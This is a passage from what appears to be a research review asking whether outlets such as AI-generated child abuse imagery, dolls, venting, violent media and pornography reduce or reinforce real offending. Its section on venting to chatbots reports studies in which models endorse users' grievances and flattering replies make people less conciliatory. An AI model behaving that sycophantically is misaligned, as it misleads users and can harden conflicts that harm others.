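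AI-generated CSAM still involves real children, both in the training data and in the output. Researchers found links to CSAM in a widely used training collection of five billion images, and developers had trained early versions of a popular generator on data that included some illegal material. Better filtering would remove the abuse images, but a model would normally still learn what children look like from pictures of real ones. Users can also produce images of a particular child, including a survivor whose abuse ended years ago or a child whose family posted an ordinary photograph. Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect survivors depicted this way to suffer the shame, anxiety and trauma already documented among victims whose images circulate.

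Critics raise three objections to the harm-reduction claim besides the failure of the methadone comparison. Moen and Sterri wrote before modern image generators, which can produce material more extreme than existing CSAM and tailor it to one user. Their argument also concerned adults, but adolescents now use image generators against classmates. And people who call generated images less harmful are comparing them with physical abuse, a standard by which almost anything seems mild.

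That last reply counts against the claim that the images are harmless. It does not refute Substitution, because judging any attempt at prevention means comparing what a man does with what he would otherwise have done. Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that the risks "appear to substantially outweigh any speculative benefit", but they measure neither. They also hold evidence for outlets to a stricter standard than evidence against them. They discount studies of national crime rates because those are not controlled experiments, but they rely on a survey of self-selected dark web users, which is not a controlled experiment either.

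Their narrow exception covers only carefully controlled material that is distinct from AI-generated CSAM and not built from representations of real children. Taken literally, the second condition excludes images from any generator trained on photographs of real children. Text about invented characters might qualify, although a language model's training data would need the same scrutiny. They leave open whether such material should be sexual at all, since it might instead meet a need for closeness. They want strict standards of evidence in either case.

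### Children's rights

Cuvalo and Wekerle (2025), in *Child sex doll and sex robot research*, base their argument on the 1989 United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which gives children a right to protection and makes their best interests a primary consideration. They conclude that children's safety comes before adults' needs, and they classify child-like dolls as a type of CSAM even though no child is involved in their use. They also report that adults seeking treatment have already used such dolls in therapeutic settings, despite the lack of evidence that the dolls help.

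The commentary *Sexual rights, child rights, and the ethics of prevention* argues that people attracted to children have the same human rights as everyone else, but that the attraction does not give them a special right to express it. The Good Lives Model treats sexual satisfaction as a good that everyone needs. The commentary replies that sexual wellbeing also includes health and justice, and that a society which licenses sexual dolls of children treats children unjustly. On that view, licensing the dolls is wrong in itself, whatever effect they have on their owners. The objection applies more strongly to a clinic or company that supplies an outlet than to someone who writes a story and keeps it private, because supplying an outlet implies public approval.

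According to the commentary, some research also repeats its participants' political views, because researchers recruit them from forums that campaign for legal access to dolls. This is a fair criticism of surveys that ask users whether their own material is harmless. The commentary's claim that most doll buyers already possess CSAM also relies on a skewed sample, because it comes from court cases, and police are more likely to catch people who have both.

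The rights argument is not absolute. The commentary accepts that the debate would take "a different trajectory" if robust evidence showed that dolls reduced contact offending. It gives the example of a recent Australian law that lets undercover police create AI-generated CSAM in approved operations, because this can help them find abused children. If saving children can justify that, it could in principle justify allowing dolls. The remaining dispute is about who must produce the evidence and what should happen until they do.

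### Who has to prove what

Opponents put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to supply an outlet. *The Conversation's No evidence that sexbots reduce harms to women and children* reports an editorial in which Cox-George and Bewley apply the precautionary principle to sex robots, arguing that clinicians should not use them until someone has tested the claimed benefits. Children cannot consent to the risk and gain nothing from an adult's satisfaction, so uncertainty should count in their favour.

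Either policy could harm children, because allowing outlets will lead to some assaults if Reinforcement is true, and banning them will if Substitution is true. A child's right to protection requires a government to choose the policy that protects children best, but does not show which policy that is. Harper and Lievesley (2020), in *Sex Doll Ownership*, point out that people hold strong views on dolls across the whole range of legal positions, with almost no data on their effects. A ban may still be right because the objects are degrading to children, but its supporters would then need to defend it on that ground rather than assume that it prevents abuse.

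The case for precaution still has some force. If a government thinks Reinforcement is twice as likely as Substitution, allowing an outlet makes sense only if it would prevent more than twice as much harm under Substitution as it would cause under Reinforcement. Nobody has reliable numbers for this comparison. Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, contrasts Arkin's proposal, which seems to give a reason to experiment, with moves in Britain and the United States to outlaw such robots. A ban that also stops research would keep the numbers unknown.

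The burden of proof should probably depend on what someone proposes to do. A clinic or company that wants to supply an outlet should have to show that the outlet is safe, as a drug manufacturer does. A government that wants to punish a person for private fiction with no real child in it should have to show that the fiction causes harm, or defend the punishment on moral grounds alone.

### What the position predicts

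The children's rights objection predicts nothing about crime, but Reinforcement does. In the laboratory, conditioning predicts that a person who repeatedly uses an outlet will respond more strongly to it and still do so days later. Among men also attracted to adults, the response to adults should weaken. Tolerance predicts that the response to the same material will fall while interest in stronger material grows. Since these predictions conflict, opponents would have to say in advance which one they expect, or either result could seem to confirm their view. Excuses for abuse should also become more common after weeks of use.

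If fiction increases offending, population data should show more offences after it becomes easier to obtain and fewer after a ban. The change might take years, because conditioning and rehearsal are supposed to build up gradually, and image generators have been widely available only since about 2022. Extortion with fabricated images and the abuse of classmates' pictures could rise much sooner, but that would not show that fiction makes its users more likely to commit contact offences.

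Reinforcement predicts that a man's heavy use of fiction will come before an increase in his CSAM viewing or attempts to approach children. The timing matters because a bad month could increase both his use of fiction and his risk. After he gives up fiction, his risk should eventually fall, though it might rise at first. The harm should be greatest among men who already make excuses for abuse and have access to children. If many men used fiction for years without wanting stronger material or changing their beliefs about children, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

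## Does venting or simulated violence reduce aggression?

Psychologists have tested catharsis far more directly for anger than for sexual urges, since they can provoke anger in a laboratory and observe how people behave after venting it. In 1959, Hornberger had an assistant insult people, then let half of them hammer nails for ten minutes. Those who hammered were more hostile toward the assistant afterward than those who didn't, the opposite of what catharsis predicts.

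### The punching-bag experiment

*Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (Bushman, 2002) describes the best-known test of venting, which involved 600 American college students. Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with very low marks and the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have read!", supposedly from another student, who did not exist.

Bushman then randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the critic, whose supposed photograph appeared on a screen. Another group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit and looking at a picture of someone exercising. The control group sat quietly for two minutes. All the students then rated their anger and played a reaction game against the critic, in which the winner of each round blasted the loser with noise. Bushman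 measured aggression by how loud and how long each student made the noise.

| What the students did | Anger (possible range 15 to 75) | Aggression (average student = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |

Students who hit the bag while thinking about the critic had the highest anger and aggression scores, whereas catharsis theory predicts they should have the lowest. They were angrier and more aggressive than the students who sat quietly, although Bushman describes the differences as small to moderate. The fitness group's aggression did not differ reliably from that of either other group.

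No group thought about the critic without hitting the bag, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hitting from the effect of brooding. Brooding seems the more likely cause of the anger, because students who thought about the critic hit the bag fewer times than the fitness group (112 against 128 on average) but still ended up angrier. If so, the seventeen-year-old's sessions with the chatbot could make him angrier, because they keep his attention on the classmate.

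Bushman's results may not apply to people who seek out a way to vent, since only 6% of the men and 1% of the women he tested ranked the punching bag first among ten activities they might do. But Bushman also cites a 1977 review in which Geen and Quanty concluded that venting calms the body only when people express their anger directly to the person who provoked them and don't fear retaliation. Venting at a substitute, which is all an outlet can offer, did not calm them.

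### The 2024 meta-analysis

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) pooled 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It separated activities that calm the body, such as meditation and slow breathing, from those that excite it, such as jogging or hitting a bag.

They expressed each result as Hedges's g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. This allows studies that used different questionnaires to be combined. Calming activities had an average g of −0.63, so the average person who did one ended up less angry or aggressive than about 74% of the comparison group. For arousing activities, g was −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09), so the average person who did one ended up less angry or aggressive than about 51% of the comparison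 group, which is practically no difference.

That average combines activities with different effects. Jogging increased anger (g = 0.71), while ball sports reduced it (−0.36). Only seven of the results came from punching or kicking objects, and their combined effect was −0.13, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.03. This is weaker evidence against venting than Bushman's experiment, because it is consistent with either a small benefit or none. Arousing activities made students angrier (0.33) but made other people slightly less angry (−0.18), so experiments on students may make venting look worse than it is for other people. Only five results came from people with a history of violence.

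The evidence for calming activities is stronger, but it depends heavily on what people said about themselves. The effect size (g) was −0.68 in self-reports but only −0.10 in ratings by parents, teachers and others, which could easily be chance. Among people the researchers had deliberately provoked, the effect shrank to −0.22 and fell just short of statistical significance. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless write that calming activities work even after provocation.

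An angry student is also an imperfect stand-in for someone who wants to kill. Bushman's students were annoyed for a few minutes with a stranger who had marked an essay harshly, and the worst they could do was play an unpleasant noise. The seventeen-year-old has a grievance against someone he knows and returns to it night after night. To act on it he would have to overcome much stronger restraints, and he might plan the attack while calm. A breathing exercise that reduced his anger might not change his wish to kill, and an outlet that made students slightly angrier might have no effect on whether anyone gets killed. The experiments do count against the general claim that acting out aggression reliably reduces it.

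### Violent video games

Video games allow a longer test, because millions of adolescents have acted out violence in them for years. Researchers have mainly debated whether the games make players more aggressive, but they can use the same data to check whether the games reduce aggression.

*Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. After controlling for how aggressive each person was at the start, it found that a player whose exposure to violent games was one standard deviation above average was later about 0.11 standard deviations more physically aggressive than average. Adding every other available control, such as family background, reduced the figure to 0.08. An association of that size would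 be too small to notice in any one teenager, but it could matter across a population if the games caused it.

*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a carer of each. Przybylski and Weinstein fixed their analysis plan before they saw any data, which removes the temptation to try several analyses and report the most striking. They used official age ratings, not the players' opinions, to judge how violent each game was, and asked the carers about the teenagers' aggression. They found no association between playing violent games and aggression. Since they questioned each family only once, they could not have detected an effect that took years to appear.

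The psychologist Christopher Ferguson has long argued that weak measures and missing controls inflate the apparent harm of violent games. His 2020 meta-analysis with Drummond and Sauer, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. The average correlation between aggressive game play and later aggression was 0.059. It was smaller in studies with longer follow-up, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that builds up over years. In the studies with the best methods it was 0.012 (confidence interval −0.010 to 0.034).

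Both camps find a very small positive association between violent games and aggression, but they disagree about whether it is causal and whether it matters. Neither finds that violent games reduce aggression. The interval for the best studies leaves almost no room for a protective effect in the average player, which is evidence against the idea that simulated violence uses up the urge.

*Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* (Kühn et al., 2019) reports similar results from a randomised trial. Adults played a violent game, a non-violent game or no game every day for two months. The groups did not differ in aggression at the end, or two months later. The trial was too small to detect an effect as slight as the one in the meta-analyses, but it would probably have detected a strong effect in either direction.

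Critics have also challenged Bushman's laboratory measure, the noise-blast game. Elson and colleagues (2014) found that researchers had scored it in at least 13 ways, and showed that the choice of method could change the size and statistical significance of a result. This criticism applies less to Bushman's finding than to some others, because he got the same pattern whether he measured the loudness or the length of the noise.

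Most players of violent games have no wish to hurt anyone, and the victims in these games are invented strangers. An average across players could hide an effect on the few who already have violent thoughts. The only hint of such a difference between groups in the Zurich cohort is between boys and girls. Eisner and colleagues found that adult-only media was linked, perhaps not causally, to later violent ideation in boys but hardly at all in girls (0.26 against 0.03).

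### Violent films and assaults

The best evidence that simulated violence can prevent real violence comes from cinemas. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared film audiences with assaults reported on the same day in the United States from 1995 to 2004. It used the release of blockbusters as a natural experiment, because whether a popular violent film is showing on a given weekend is unrelated to how inclined people are to be violent.

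Dahl and DellaVigna found that assaults fell when more people watched violent films. For each extra million viewers, violent crime fell by 1.1 to 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by more between midnight and 6 a.m. They estimate that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

Catharsis could in principle explain this, but a simpler explanation fits better: people can't start fights in bars while they are sitting in a cinema. Violent films attract an unusually large share of the people who would otherwise get into fights, so they keep more potential attackers off the street than a romantic comedy does. Dahl and DellaVigna call this "voluntary incapacitation". It explains the fall in the evening, when much of the audience was still in the cinema or on its way there. It doesn't explain the larger fall after midnight, when the films were over. Dahl and DellaVigna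 found signs that lower alcohol consumption accounted for part of that later fall, because people who spend the evening at a film also drink less, though catharsis might seem more plausible at that hour.

The study found no measurable rise or fall in assaults over the following three weeks, and so no sign that the films brought relief beyond that night. Its method cannot detect effects that take years to appear.

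Laboratory experiments generally find that violent films make people more aggressive for a short time. These experiments usually compare a violent film with a dull one. People who would otherwise spend a Saturday night drinking for hours may still be less violent if they go to a violent film instead.

This supports a form of Substitution in which the outlet's content hardly matters, since any film that drew the same men away from the same bars should have worked as well. The seventeen-year-old uses his chatbot at home at night, when his classmate is in no danger from him, so it doesn't replace time when he might hurt him. An evening football club might prevent more violence than the chatbot if it occupied the hours when the two boys would otherwise meet.

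### Do violent thoughts predict violence?

Someone who acts out a killing with a chatbot probably has violent thoughts already, so it matters how dangerous such thoughts are. They are common, as the surveys of undergraduates and Zurich teenagers showed, and they tend to fade. Eisner and colleagues asked their Zurich participants at ages 17, 20 and 24 about any thoughts in the past month of killing, injuring or humiliating someone. Violent thoughts fell between 17 and 20 in both sexes and kept falling until 24 in men. The difference between the sexes halved over the same period.

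The people who had the most such thoughts at 17 still tended to have more than others at 20. The association between the two ages was 0.51, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Violent thoughts are therefore partly a passing feature of adolescence and partly a lasting trait, and a clinician can't tell which from a single questionnaire.

Grisso and colleagues (2000), in *Violent Thoughts and Violent Behavior Following Hospitalization for Mental Disorder*, followed more than 1,000 American psychiatric patients after discharge. About a third had reported violent thoughts while in hospital, roughly twice the proportion among people in the community. Those thoughts predicted violence in the first 20 weeks after discharge only in some groups, including patients with severe symptoms and those who continued to report violent thoughts.

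In a later study, researchers followed 200 people with early signs of psychosis for two years, according to Columbia University Medical Center. At the start, 56 reported violent thoughts, and eight of the 200 committed violence during the follow-up. So at least 48 of the 56, or 86%, did not become violent. That figure somewhat understates the danger, because staff stepped in to treat ten other people whose thoughts had developed into plans.

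Eisner and colleagues also review research, with samples from the general population, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders, in which people who rehearsed aggressive scripts were more likely to be violent later. The HCR-20, a guide clinicians widely use to assess the risk of violence, includes an item on violent thoughts.

Studies of murderers, terrorists and school shooters make the link between violent fantasy and violence look much stronger, because many of these people had long been preoccupied with grievance and revenge. But these studies leave out people who had the same thoughts and didn't act on them. Reports about attackers who had used chatbots have the same problem. Suppose ten in every million 17-year-old boys kill someone in a given year, and all ten fantasised about it first. If a quarter of the million have such fantasies, 249,990 of those 250,000 boys kill nobody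 that year. A clinician who predicted a killing from the fantasy alone would be wrong almost every time.

The finding on persistence is the most useful one for judging outlets. Acting out a killing every night could move a boy into the higher-risk group if it kept alive a thought that would otherwise have faded by age 20, or keep him out of that group if it helped him lose interest. The cohort studies measured people's thoughts but not what they did with them, so they cannot show which effect occurs. Bushman's punching-bag result gives some reason to fear that acting out the thought would keep it alive.

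### Venting to an AI

In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked 150 participants to vent about a frustrating experience with another person, once to a chatbot and once in a private journal, a week apart. The chatbot was Snapchat's My AI and each conversation lasted ten minutes, according to a summary by SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research. Participants felt less anger, fear and frustration after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but sadness and stress did not differ, and participants did not feel more supported.

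Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, randomly assigned 279 people to vent either to a chatbot or to a supposed human whose replies were lightly edited chatbot output. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Everyone vented, so some of the improvement might have come from the passing of time.

The largest of these experiments tested something closer to therapy than to venting. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) had 1,208 American employees describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with a chatbot instructed to help them see the event differently, for instance by suggesting that a rude colleague might have troubles of his own. Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. Again, every participant talked to a chatbot, so there was no group without a conversation for comparison, but Li and Shih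 did compare versions of the chatbot. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points when the chatbot also acknowledged their feelings and by 0.92 when it did not.

All three experiments measured mood, and a person can feel better without becoming less likely to hurt anyone. He may feel better because the chatbot agreed that the other person deserves to be hurt. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for this kind of agreement in about 9,000 replies that a version of GPT-5.6 gave to Reddit posts. They distinguished endorsing the writer's view of who was to blame from soothing the writer or offering another way to see the situation. Replies to people venting contained more endorsement than replies to people seeking advice, by about a third of a standard deviation. Telling the model to act as a close friend increased endorsement,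 and telling it to act as a therapist reduced it.

Ordinary readers spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful. An angry user may therefore prefer a chatbot that confirms his grievance without realising that it does so. Chi and colleagues studied single replies and did not measure their effect on readers.

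*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to that effect. Participants considered a conflict with another person and got replies from either a flattering model or one more willing to disagree. Those who got flattering replies were 28% less willing to repair the conflict when they read a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing when they chatted live. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. The experiment measured stated intentions, and refusing to apologise is very different from violence. But the result fits Bushman's, since in both cases people stayed focused on their own grievance and became less conciliatory.

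Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, told American supervisors to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while using it for two work tasks. The supervisors then wrote emails to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a safety check on a product. Independent raters judged the emails from supervisors who had blamed ChatGPT to be more hostile than those from supervisors who had praised it. Because the reported difference is between blame and praise, praise may have made people kinder while blame had no effect. The participants were also following instructions, not venting their own anger.

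Unlike Bushman's students, angry participants in these experiments could not retaliate against the person who had angered them. Researchers could repeat Bushman's experiment, replacing the punching bag with a chatbot that plays the critic. They could compare this with a chatbot that helps students see the insult differently, and with sitting still for two minutes.

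## Pornography and sexual violence: does the effect depend on the person?

The third position is that the same material has little effect on most people but raises the risk in a few. Adult pornography is the best place to test this, because researchers have studied it and sexual violence for about fifty years. Psychologist Neil Malamuth has made the most developed case for the position, but the most striking evidence comes from only 27 men.

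*Adding fuel to the fire* (Malamuth, 2018) describes an analysis of 1,713 male American students surveyed in the 1980s. Malamuth and two co-authors classed 218 of them as high-risk because of traits such as hostility towards women. Of those, 27 read pornographic magazines "very frequently". Virtually all of the 27 admitted to rape, and they averaged more than 8 on a ten-point scale of sexual aggression, compared with about 2.5 for high-risk men who read the magazines less often. Among low-risk men, reading the magazines made no significant difference.

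If the magazines caused that gap, they made 1.6% of the men much more dangerous and did not change most of the others. But the survey asked about everything at once, so the gap may exist because the most aggressive men chose to buy the most magazines.

### The confluence model

Malamuth explains this with the confluence model, first proposed in 1986, in which men become sexually aggressive mainly when two sets of traits come together. The first, hostile masculinity, combines a hostile distrust of women with sexual pleasure in dominating them. The second, impersonal sex, is a preference for sex without emotional attachment, and often follows a violent home and a delinquent adolescence. Having both raises a man's risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

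Pornography is a secondary factor in this model, like heavy drinking or friends who approve of coercion. It would matter only in men whose other traits already make them dangerous. Malamuth suggests that it can have a "tipping point" effect on such men, leading them to act on a tendency they already have.

Malamuth, Hald and Koss (2011), in *Pornography, Individual Differences in Risk and Men's Acceptance of Violence Against Women*, tested this for attitudes, using data from 2,972 men in the same 1980s survey. On each of the two sets of traits, men in the lowest quarter scored 1, those in the middle half 2 and those in the highest quarter 3. Multiplying the two scores gave a risk level from 1 to 9. The table shows how far three of the groups accepted violence against women. Zero is the average for all the men, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

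| How often they read the magazines | Very low risk (180 men) | Moderate risk (723 men) | High risk (185 men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.53 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Seldom | −0.53 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Somewhat frequently | −0.41 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Very frequently | −0.28 | 0.21 | 1.02 |

Only in the high-risk group did attitudes differ reliably with reading. Across the whole sample, the correlation between reading and attitudes was just 0.12.

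The high-risk column depends on very few men, since 17 of them read the magazines very frequently and 11 never did. Those 11 were less accepting of violence than moderate-risk men who never read the magazines, which is odd if the risky traits themselves encourage such attitudes. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap. The figures also show a strong selection effect, with 39% of high-risk men reading the magazines at least somewhat frequently, compared with 10% of men at very low risk.

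Malamuth describes an experiment that rules out selection because researchers randomly assigned young Danish adults to see pornography or not. Afterwards, men low in agreeableness, a personality trait that covers kindness and cooperation, were more accepting of violence against women if they had seen pornography, but other men were not. This is good evidence that pornography can briefly change some men's attitudes, but the experiment did not measure behaviour.

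### Where the predicted pattern breaks down

The pattern has been much harder to find outside the 1980s data. It appeared in three online surveys of 3,482 young men in the United States and Canada when researchers asked about nine pornographic magazines, but not when they asked about all pornography, including online material. Hardly anyone read the magazines by then, so the result may reflect the kind of man who still did more than any effect of pornography.

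Kohut, Landripet and Štulhofer (2020), in *Testing the Confluence Model*, followed boys of about 16 in two Croatian cities, 936 in Zagreb and 743 in Rijeka. About every five months, the boys answered questions about pornography, their attitudes to women, their sexual experience, and whether they had kissed, touched or done anything sexual with someone who did not want it. Pornography use did not predict later aggression in either city, even among boys with both sets of risky traits. Hostility towards women predicted it in Rijeka, but not once the analysis controlled for traits such as sensation seeking.

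This is the most direct test of whether pornography use comes before aggression, but only 21% of the Zagreb boys and 56% of the Rijeka boys had complete data. Kohut and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically. The boys with missing answers were more hostile to women on average, so the study may have lost track of the boys the confluence model is about.

The Croatian study also covered pornography in general. Studies of violent or extreme material find a link with aggression more often, though not always the one the model predicts. Malamuth, Lamade and colleagues (2021), in *Factors predictive of sexual violence*, surveyed 1,148 male students at 13 American colleges. As the model predicts, men who combined hostile masculinity with impersonal sex reported especially high levels of sexual violence. Men who watched extreme pornography, such as depictions of rape, also reported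 more sexual violence, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.27. If pornography mattered only to men already at risk, this link should have been stronger in men with more hostile masculinity, but it was not reliably so.

In *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, Huntington, Pearlman and Orchowski (2022) report a similar result for American boys in tenth grade. Those who had seen violent pornography reported more sexual aggression, with and without physical contact. Malamuth also describes an American study that surveyed 1,586 people aged 10 to 21 in six waves. Those currently seeing violent pornography were much more likely to begin committing sexual violence, even after the researchers controlled for other factors. Since the exposure was current, it may have begun at about the same time as the violence.

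The content may therefore matter as much as the person. The two are hard to separate, because someone aroused by coercion will look for depictions of it.

### Motive, restraint and opportunity

Michael Seto's motivation-facilitation model explains sexual offending as the result of a motive combined with weak restraint and an opportunity, which gives a clearer idea of how an outlet might affect risk. *The Motivation-Facilitation Model of Sexual Offending* (Seto, 2017) lists three motives: a paraphilia (an intense and lasting sexual interest in something unusual, such as children or sex without consent), a high sex drive, and a strong wish for new partners. Lasting traits such as poor self-control can weaken restraint, and so can temporary states such as drunkenness, a bad mood or strong arousal.

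In this model, one session with an outlet could have several effects. It might strengthen the motive over the long run, but it also takes up time when the man might have had an opportunity to offend. Arousal weakens his restraint during the session, and orgasm then removes the arousal. A man who is interrupted, or who uses the outlet to build up excitement before meeting someone, gets the arousal without the relief. Total hours of use would not show these effects.

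In an experiment Seto describes, researchers used music to put 48 men who had not offended in a good, bad or neutral mood, then measured their sexual response to stories. Stories with violence or without consent aroused the men less than stories about consenting sex, but the difference was smaller in a good or bad mood than in a neutral one. A man's response to the same story can therefore change from day to day with his mood.

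In *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, Saqib and Davidson (2023) surveyed 412 men and found that those who watched pornography to manage their moods reported more sexual aggression, and that hostile masculinity and impersonal sex did not explain the link. Unhappiness may cause both the pornography use and the aggression, and the men were not using an outlet to avoid offending. Still, the finding is relevant to the claim that outlets help people cope, because defenders of outlets often have in mind a man who turns to one when he feels desperate.

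Seto and colleagues found a link between a high sex drive and acting on fantasies for coercive interests, but not for sexual interest in children. A fantasy of coercion should therefore cause more concern in a man with a high sex drive. Lievesley and colleagues describe work by Willis and Bartels, who found that people were more likely to act on a fantasy when doing so seemed feasible. That may partly explain why the link did not hold for sexual interest in children, since the law and a lack of access make it harder to act on.

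Some researchers give fantasy an even larger role. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* describes a revised confluence model in which factors such as childhood abuse and callousness lead to coercion mainly through aggressive sexual fantasies. If that is right, an outlet that strengthens such fantasies could do more harm than one that only arouses. But Seto warns that researchers can be tempted to infer causes from correlations when they use models of sexual offending, including his own.

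### Denmark, the Czech Republic and Norway

If pornography has a large effect on sexual violence, crime should change when a country legalises it. Denmark legalised written pornography in 1967 and pictures in 1969. The criminologist Berl Kutchinsky found that reports of several sex crimes in Copenhagen fell sharply around then, although rape did not follow the same pattern. He also surveyed residents to find out whether they had just become less likely to call the police. More relaxed attitudes seemed to explain the fall in reports of exhibitionism, but not the fall in the molestation of girls. He attributed that second decrease to pornography.

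In *Pornography and Rape* (1991), Kutchinsky compared Denmark, Sweden, West Germany and the United States between 1964 and 1984. Pornography became easy to obtain in all four countries, and rape did not rise faster than non-sexual violence in any of them. This is evidence against a large harmful effect, but weaker evidence of a benefit, because the same years brought contraception, more sex outside marriage and new ideas about which acts to report.

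Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss (2011), in *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*, compared police records from before and after 1989, when pornography became legal. Reported rape did not increase, and reported child sexual abuse fell. But the same problem is worse here, because a study of one country with one date of change cannot separate the effect of pornography from that of the end of communist rule.

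Norway allows a better comparison because a public programme with limited funds brought broadband to some areas before others between 2000 and 2008. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, used this roll-out as a natural experiment and found that reported rapes and other sex crimes rose substantially with internet use. They considered whether victims had become more willing to report crimes, offenders had found victims more easily online, or the internet had made some people more inclined to offend, plausibly through pornography. They concluded that reporting and easier contact could not account for the whole increase.

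The Norwegian design is the strongest of the three, since a nationwide change in attitudes or policing would have affected areas both with and without broadband. But it measured the effect of internet access, and there was no record of what people watched. Broadband also brought dating sites, chat rooms and new ways to contact strangers, and separating their effects from those of pornography requires further assumptions.

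Malamuth points out that we can infer little about individuals from national figures, and American campus crime figures show how easily such data can mislead. Between 2001 and 2011, every type of reported campus crime became rarer except forcible sex offences, which rose from 1.9 to 2.2 per 10,000 students. Internet pornography might explain this rise, but students may also have become more willing to report offences.

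Malamuth extrapolates from the 1980s survey to a rise of about 1% in sexual assaults, though without a detailed calculation. A rise that small would not be detectable in police records, because many other things affect reporting. National statistics can therefore be evidence against the claim that pornography greatly changes the rate of sexual violence, but they cannot rule out that it makes a few men more likely to commit it.

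### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses pool studies of individuals, but those studies measure different things. Malamuth describes one that pooled 33 laboratory experiments with 2,040 participants, which measured aggression through acts such as giving someone an electric shock. Pictures of nudity alone reduced aggression, while depictions of sexual acts increased it, whether or not the acts were consensual. A weakness of these experiments, as with Bushman's noise blasts, is that participants knew they were in a laboratory where nobody would punish them.

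Malamuth, Hald and Koss cite a meta-analysis of surveys that found an average correlation of 0.18 between pornography use and acceptance of violence against women, and 0.13 for non-violent pornography alone.

The two most cited meta-analyses of behaviour reach opposite conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) pooled 22 general-population studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression, with an average correlation of about 0.28. The link was stronger for verbal pressure than for physical force, and violent content seemed to strengthen it.

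Ferguson and Hartley (2022), in *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, reviewed experiments, surveys and population studies. They found no link between non-violent pornography and sexual aggression, and only a weak correlation for violent pornography. Evidence from studies that followed people over time was especially weak. Ferguson argues, much as he does about violent video games, that better methods yield smaller effects.

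Some of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Wright and colleagues looked only at acts that people reported having committed. Ferguson and Hartley also included laboratory experiments and national crime rates, and put more trust in studies with stronger methods. They found smaller effects in those studies and larger ones in studies that cited only supporting research.

A correlation of 0.28 means that pornography use accounts for about 8% of the variation in reported aggression, before controlling for other causes. Someone who already believes that pornography can cause aggression, because experiments show short-term effects, will see 8% as a serious contribution to a serious crime. Others will start from the selection effect, in which men who want coercive or impersonal sex watch more pornography, and expect a correlation of about that size even if pornography doesn't cause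 aggression. Ferguson and Hartley accept that violent pornography and aggression are correlated, but say that current evidence cannot show which leads to the other.

The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find a stronger link for violent than for non-violent pornography, and neither shows that pornography prevents aggression in the people who use it. Ferguson and Hartley report that sexual aggression tends to be lower where pornography is easier to obtain, but that finding rests on population studies that have the same problems as the Danish and Czech studies.

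Recent reviews by researchers who study convicted offenders lean towards the third position. According to Safer Society's *Internet Pornography and Sexual Offending*, a summary of a chapter by Seto and Angela Eke, pornography seems most likely to have a bad effect on people already prone to offend, such as antisocial men who pursue casual sex and are willing to coerce a partner. Paquette, Brouillette-Alarie and Seto, in *Pornography use, offense-supportive cognitions, atypical sexual interests, and sexual offending against children*, write that studies do not support a direct effect on sexual offending, and treat a "catalytic effect" in predisposed men as a hypothesis. Calling it a hypothesis is fair, because the idea is plausible and some experiments support it, but the best attempt to confirm it over time failed.

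### Does pornography use escalate?

Pornography might also raise risk gradually, by leading some men from ordinary material to violent or illegal material. The research on this is weaker than the research on aggression, partly because nobody has a good measure of escalation.

van de Vusse (2025), in *Behind the Screen*, a master's thesis, counted a man as escalating if he watched a category of pornography more than he found it arousing. By that measure, the commonest forms of escalation among 126 young men were vaginal sex (27%), oral sex (24%) and heterosexual content in general (23%). The measure seems mainly to have picked up men who watched ordinary pornography without much enthusiasm. The average score was slightly below zero, so the typical man watched a little less than his arousal would suggest. Sensation seeking and self-control did not predict escalation separately. Van de Vusse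 did find that the effect of sensation seeking depended on self-control, but only 56 men had complete scores.

de Roos and Willkomm, whose study of 228 men linked drawn pornography to CSAM, used a related score and found that watching without much arousal was disproportionately common for violent, fetish and other niche material. Many of the men were unsure what they had seen, since 10% said they had watched pornography that was illegal in their country and another 21% did not know.

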